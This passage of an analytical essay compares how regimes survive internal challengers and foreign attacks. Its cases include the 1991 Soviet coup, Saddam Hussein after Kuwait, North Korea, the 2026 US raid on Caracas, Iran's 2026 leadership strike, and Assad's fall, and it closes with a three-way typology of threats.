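On 18 August 1991 a group that included the vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, and the next morning they declared a state of emergency. Formally, they commanded every armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic that June, climbed onto a tank outside the republic's parliament and called for a general strike. Some tank crews moved to guard the building. The commander of the paratroopers, General Pavel Grachev, stayed in contact with both sides and kept his men back. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, who would have led an assault on the parliament, decided not to take part. Three young men died in the early hours of 21 August trying to stop armoured vehicles nearby, and the defence minister ordered the troops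 out later that day.

Conscience was probably only part of the reason the officers refused. Yeltsin, unlike the plotters, had won an election, so an officer could reasonably doubt whose orders were lawful. Anyone who fired on the crowd also risked ending up on the losing side. The officers talked to one another too, so their refusals were far from independent.

The plotters were internal challengers, since they removed the ruler, but they were trying to save the regime from his reforms. Their failure led to its collapse. Yeltsin banned the Communist Party in Russia, more than nine in ten Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev resigned on Christmas Day. The Soviet Union had become 15 states without a foreign invasion. The effect on liberty varied greatly among them. Voters in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have regularly replaced their governments since, but Turkmenistan's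 Communist Party chief stayed on as president and ruled as a dictator until he died in 2006.

### Saddam Hussein after Kuwait

Saddam Hussein survived a military disaster in early 1991. Iraq had occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out at the end of February in a ground campaign that lasted 100 hours. Coalition troops then held part of southern Iraq. President George H. W. Bush had called on Iraqis to force Saddam aside, and in March retreating soldiers and Shia civilians rebelled in the south, as did Kurdish fighters in the north. Within weeks the rebels held most of Iraq's 18 provinces.

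Saddam still had much of the Republican Guard, the force he had enlarged and trained to fight Iran. About half its tanks had escaped the coalition. At the ceasefire talks, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, agreed to let Iraq fly helicopters because its bridges were down, and the Iraqis used the helicopters to fire on rebels. Some rebels in the south killed party officials and carried portraits of Iranian clerics. This gave Sunni officers good reason to fear Saddam's fall, which fits Paine's argument that such officers fight hardest for a ruler. By early April the government had retaken the cities and killed tens of thousands of people.

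Defeating a population takes far less force than defeating a strong foreign army. Iraqi tanks that were badly outmatched in Kuwait were enough to defeat people with rifles. The coalition stopped short of Baghdad because Bush chose to halt, partly to avoid occupying the country, and not because Iraq's defences held it back. Saddam's survival therefore depended as much on Bush's restraint as on his own guards.

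In the south, people lived under Saddam for another 12 years, until an American invasion removed him. In the north, more than a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. American, British and French forces then created a protected zone and kept Iraqi aircraft out of it. This protection from their own state gave the Kurds some liberty, and in May 1992 they elected their own parliament.

### Safe from both threats in North Korea

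North Korea nearly disappeared in October 1950, when United Nations forces captured its capital, and only Chinese troops saved it. Nobody has invaded since the fighting stopped in 1953. Its artillery can reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, it has had a defence treaty with China since 1961, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It is hard to say how much each of these matters, or whether anyone would have invaded without them.

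North Korea's government protects itself from its own people with neighbourhood groups that report on their members, several security agencies that watch one another, and punishments that extend to an offender's family. Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, probably the country's second most powerful official, executed in 2013. A famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps more than a million, but did not lead to a serious revolt.

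The North Korean state is strong against both foreign enemies and its own population, so its people have an independent government but almost no say in it. The army has about 1.2 million members in a population of some 26 million, which makes Andreski's military participation ratio nearly 5 per cent. Andreski would have expected a ratio this high to win ordinary people some concessions, but North Korean soldiers, like Stalin's, have no safe way to refuse orders together.

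Nuclear weapons also ease the guardianship dilemma for Kim. They deter an invasion even if the regular army fights badly, so he can choose generals for loyalty with less risk to the border. The government also guards its borders to keep people in. During the Covid pandemic, it put up more fences along the Chinese frontier and ordered guards to shoot people who approached. The number of North Koreans reaching the South fell from more than 1,000 in 2019 to 63 in 2021.

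### The raid on Caracas

Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president from 2013, also seemed secure against his own people. He claimed victory in the 2024 presidential election without publishing the detailed results, and the protests that followed did not force him out. He trusted his own forces so little that he used Cuban bodyguards, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Foreign guards are a sensible precaution against a coup because they have few ties to local plotters and could hardly govern the country themselves.

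Nicolás Maduro's security forces could not protect him from American special forces. On 3 January 2026 the United States sent 150 aircraft to seize him, according to Semafor's *How the US' brazen raid on Caracas unfolded* (2026). American spies and a source inside the Venezuelan government had tracked his movements, and soldiers had practised on a replica of his house. They caught Maduro and his wife before the couple could reach a safe room. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the attackers cut off electricity and digital communications, disabled radars and bombed air defences to clear a path for the helicopters. The raid killed 32 Cubans and, by the first count, 23 Venezuelan troops. *Aftermath of US intervention*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a later official figure of 47 troops.

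*Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, by the American think tank CSIS, attributes the poor state of Venezuela's armed forces to neglect, corruption, low morale and cronyism. Cronyism is to be expected when a ruler promotes officers for loyalty, but corruption and neglect have other causes too. Even a well-run Venezuelan air force would have had little chance against the American one.

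Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president two days after the raid, in a ceremony led by her brother Jorge, who heads the National Assembly. The defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, had already backed her (WTOP News, *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada*, 2026). At her first cabinet meeting, she sat between him and the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, who wore a hat with the words "To doubt is treason" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Donald Trump said the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, lacked support and respect in Venezuela.

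Rodríguez was still governing in early December 2026, although the term the courts had allowed her ran out in July, according to La Nación's *María Corina Machado renews call for the release of political prisoners*. She made more than 50 government appointments in her first six months, according to Fermín's *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026), so the ruling group had changed since Maduro's rule.

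Maduro is in a New York jail, but chavismo, the movement that ruled with him and is named after his predecessor Hugo Chávez, still runs the state. A commentary from the University of Wollongong argued in January that autocracies draw their strength from bureaucracies and security forces as well as from leaders, and that Trump was now propping up Maduro's regime. Dib (2026), in *Two months without Maduro in Venezuela*, likewise found in March that the structures of authoritarian government remained in place despite some openings. However, Rodríguez now has to satisfy Washington. Trump warned her that she might fare worse than Maduro if she did not do the right thing. By June his administration was overseeing Venezuela's oil sales and administering the revenue, according to a later report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

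The raid damaged Venezuela's independence but did not change its borders. This was not a state death by Fazal's definition, since Venezuela has not formally handed over its foreign policy. But another country now handles the Venezuelan government's main income, which leaves the government little room to defy that country.

Venezuelans have gained some freedom but still cannot choose their ruler. The legal-aid group Foro Penal counted 711 political detainees in late January and 319 at the end of November, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela’s Acting Leader Promises Pardons* (2026), while another rights group puts the number above 400. Machado returned from exile in October and says in The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026) that she can move freely in the streets but that "here we are all watched".

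Venezuela has not set an election date. American officials want it to renew its top court and then its electoral authority, after which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant and start a six-month period for calling a vote. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) found no statement from either government on what happens if the first step is late. According to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026), Jorge Rodríguez promised in December to recognise the result of any constitutional election, but this requires little of him until someone calls one.

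Much of the improvement has come from American pressure. If the United States loses interest, Venezuelans will have to defend the improvement themselves, and so far they have gained little control over their own government.

### Air strikes and protests in Iran

Iran failed to defend its airspace, and its regime later faced the largest challenge from its own people in years. During a 12-day war in June 2025, Israeli attacks killed senior commanders and badly damaged Iran's air defences, according to *'The regime is only buying time'* in the Israeli outlet Ynetnews. The United States joined the war and bombed nuclear sites, but the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, survived.

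In late December, Iranian merchants and shopkeepers began protesting against the falling value of the currency. By 9 January the unrest had spread to all 31 provinces and a rights group in Norway had counted at least 51 dead protesters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s supreme leader vows to crack down on protesters, blames Trump* (2026). On 17 January, after the protests had subsided, Khamenei said that "a few thousand" people had died and blamed American and Israeli agents, as AFP reported in Geo News' *Iran president says any attack on supreme leader would be declaration of war* (2026). A Newsweek report carried by Vesti.bg's *Иранците питат Тръмп* also puts civilian deaths in the thousands, but attributes them to the security forces.

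Six weeks later the regime could suppress crowds but could not protect its leader from an air attack. On 28 February, the first day of a new American and Israeli war on Iran, an air strike killed Khamenei. The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, picked his son Mojtaba on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Trump told Iranians to take control of their government. Reza Pahlavi, son of the last shah, urged them to keep striking and called on soldiers to change sides, but neither the government nor the armed forces collapsed.

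Khosro Isfahani, who works for an exile opposition group, offers one explanation in the Newsweek report. He says Khamenei had spent decades embedding the Revolutionary Guards in internal security, intelligence and the economy, so killing their commanders could not quickly dismantle the system of repression. Ali Alfoneh, a specialist on the Guards, adds that a collective leadership was already running much of the country in Khamenei's last years. The January killings may also have mattered, since many of the people most willing to march were dead, in prison or frightened. The bombardment also made it dangerous to gather.

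By November, six men from the national security council dominated decisions, according to *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. They included the commander of the Guards, the speaker of parliament and the elected president, Masoud Pezeshkian. In July, Iran International's *Iran tells pro-government rallies to continue until leader orders otherwise* noted that Mojtaba Khamenei had not appeared in public and communicated through written statements. As in Venezuela, an attack from abroad removed the ruler and left much of the ruling group in place. The Iranian group changed how it made decisions but, unlike Rodríguez, did not end up working under American supervision.

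Daily life in Iran has become freer in some respects. The Economist describes more women going without the veil, restaurants in Tehran that serve wine, and the return of a pop star whom a court had sentenced in his absence. But the authorities have continued to execute protesters, which The Jerusalem Post's *Iran continues executing protesters in bid to crush the next uprising* describes as part of an attempt to dismantle protest networks. Although the government tolerates more unveiled women, it may be no more willing to tolerate organised opponents, and Iranians still can't replace their rulers.

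### Syria and its foreign backers

Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024 is harder to classify. The rebels who took Damascus were mostly Syrians and wanted to replace him as ruler, so by the usual definition he failed to defend his rule against his own population. But neither side could have fought as it did without help from other countries.

The main rebel group, the Islamist Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, governed a pocket of north-western Syria where Turkish troops had for years deterred Assad from attacking in force. Turkey also paid and armed another rebel coalition that joined the 2024 offensive. Assad had relied on Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah since early in the civil war, and on Russian aircraft since 2015. By late 2024 Russia was using most of its forces in Ukraine, and Israel had killed many of Hezbollah's leaders. The offensive began on 27 November. Assad's conscripts, who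 earned too little to live on, left their posts in large numbers. On 4 December he announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but, as with Ceaușescu, raising pay did not save him, and he fled to Moscow four days later.

One way to classify such a case is to ask what would have happened without foreign help. Assad might well have fallen a decade earlier without Russia and Iran, and the rebels would probably have had no safe base to start from without Turkey. Foreign support therefore strengthened both sides, but they were still fighting over who would govern Syria, and Syrians took over. It seems more accurate to call this an internal contest with large foreign support than an invasion.

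The regime's fall then weakened the defence of the territory. Within days Israel bombed Syrian warships, aircraft and air defences, and moved troops into a buffer zone beside the Golan Heights. The rebel leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president in January 2025. Syrians could criticise their government more openly than under Assad. But in March, fighting and massacres on the coast killed about 1,400 people, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority. In October, regional committees rather than the public chose most of a new parliament, and al-Sharaa was to appoint the rest.

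### When the parties dispute whose territory it is

Secessionists want to take a province out of the state, not to replace the ruler. If they succeed, the ruler may lose only that province. To the government, this is a threat to its territory, but it comes from people who live inside the borders it claims.

Lithuania declared independence from the Soviet Union in March 1990. In January 1991 Soviet troops attacked the television tower in its capital, Vilnius, and 14 people died. Moscow considered Lithuania a Soviet republic and the operation an internal matter. Most Lithuanians considered the operation an attack by an occupier, and the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of 1940. After Moscow accepted Lithuania's independence in September 1991, everyone would have considered the same operation an invasion.

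Taiwan raises the same difficulty today. Its government buys missiles to sink an invasion fleet and considers this territorial defence. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as a Chinese province and the missiles as an obstacle to reunification. The cost ratio still applies, because it requires only a named attacker, a named defender and an outcome, in this case Chinese control of the island. But neither the ratio nor a count of weapons can settle who has the better claim to the land.

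Independence doesn't determine whether the people of a breakaway state are free. Almost all Eritrean voters chose independence from Ethiopia in 1993, after a 30-year war, and Eritrea has not held a national election since. Taiwan's voters, by contrast, have replaced the governing party several times.

### Calling opponents foreign agents

Rulers can also deliberately blur the two contests by describing people who want to remove them as servants of a foreign enemy. Khamenei called the protesters of January 2026 "mercenaries for foreigners". State media called demonstrators terrorists, according to Millennium Post's *‘Protesters ruining their own streets for Trump’*. After Trump said it was time for new leadership in Iran, Pezeshkian replied that an attack on the supreme leader would amount to a full-scale war with the Iranian nation. His statement was useful as a deterrent to foreigners, but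 it also equated the ruler with the nation a few days after the ruler's forces had killed thousands of Iranians.

Some governments have put the label "foreign agent" into law. In 2012 Russia began requiring organisations to register as foreign agents if they received money from abroad and took part in loosely defined political activity. Since 2022 the authorities have been able to apply the label to anyone they consider under foreign influence, even if they receive no foreign money.

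The accusation that a ruler's opponents are foreign agents sometimes has a factual basis. A source inside Maduro's government helped the Americans find him, and the opponents of James II invited a Dutch army to England. Trump's promises to help Iranian protesters probably made Khamenei's accusation easier to believe. But a foreign government's support for protesters doesn't make them its agents. The Iranian protests began with shopkeepers whose money was losing its value, and they had a reason to march whatever Trump said.

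Only some of the measures a ruler takes against people in his own country also protect him from foreign attack. Arresting an official who sells the president's timetable to a foreign intelligence service protects the president from a raid, but shooting into a crowd of shopkeepers does nothing to stop a foreign bomber.

A government can also keep using the label after its policy towards the foreign power has stopped being consistent. In December Rodríguez apologised to Venezuelans on behalf of those who had called for international sanctions and attacks on their country, clearly meaning the opposition. At the time she was governing under strong pressure from the United States, as Boursorama's *Venezuela : la présidente annonce des grâces politiques, veut renégocier la dette extérieure* (2026) reports, and was opening the oil industry to foreign investors at Washington's urging.

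### Removing a ruler without taking the country

Foreign states defeated Maduro and Khamenei without first having to conquer their countries, and neither of the two ratios measures how hard it was to do so. Suppose an invader would need $40 billion to conquer a state with good missiles along its border roads, and challengers inside the country would need $6 billion to remove its ruler. A foreign raid on the palace might cost $1 billion. Neither the missiles nor the city's surveillance cameras would raise that figure, because the missiles cover roads that helicopters don't use and the cameras watch the city's own residents.

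A third category, defence against foreign removal, is therefore worth having.

| Attacker | What the attacker wants | What can protect against it | A case in which the protection failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state | The country's land or independence | An army, terrain, allies, nuclear weapons | Kuwait, 1990 |
| People inside the state | To remove the ruler | Guards, police, surveillance, concessions | The Soviet Union, 1991 |
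| Another state | To remove the ruler without conquering the country | Air defence, secrecy, bunkers, the threat of retaliation | Iran, 2026 |

This category should be narrow. When Vietnam overthrew Cambodia's government and installed another, it took control of the state. That counts as a failure of territorial defence, even though Vietnam annexed nothing. Venezuela is a borderline case, because the United States removed only its leader but then gained considerable power over his successors.

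A foreign state can also remove a ruler without removing the regime. In both Venezuela and Iran, the people who already commanded the security forces were best placed to take over, and whether the population could choose a government depended mainly on them. A foreign state that wants to free a population would also have to change the balance of power inside the country, which takes much longer than a raid.

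A ruler who guards against being removed by a foreign power can become more exposed at home. If he stays in a bunker, changes his plans at the last minute and avoids telephones, foreign spies will find it harder to locate him. But he will also find it harder to meet his generals, check what they tell him and notice when they begin making decisions without him.
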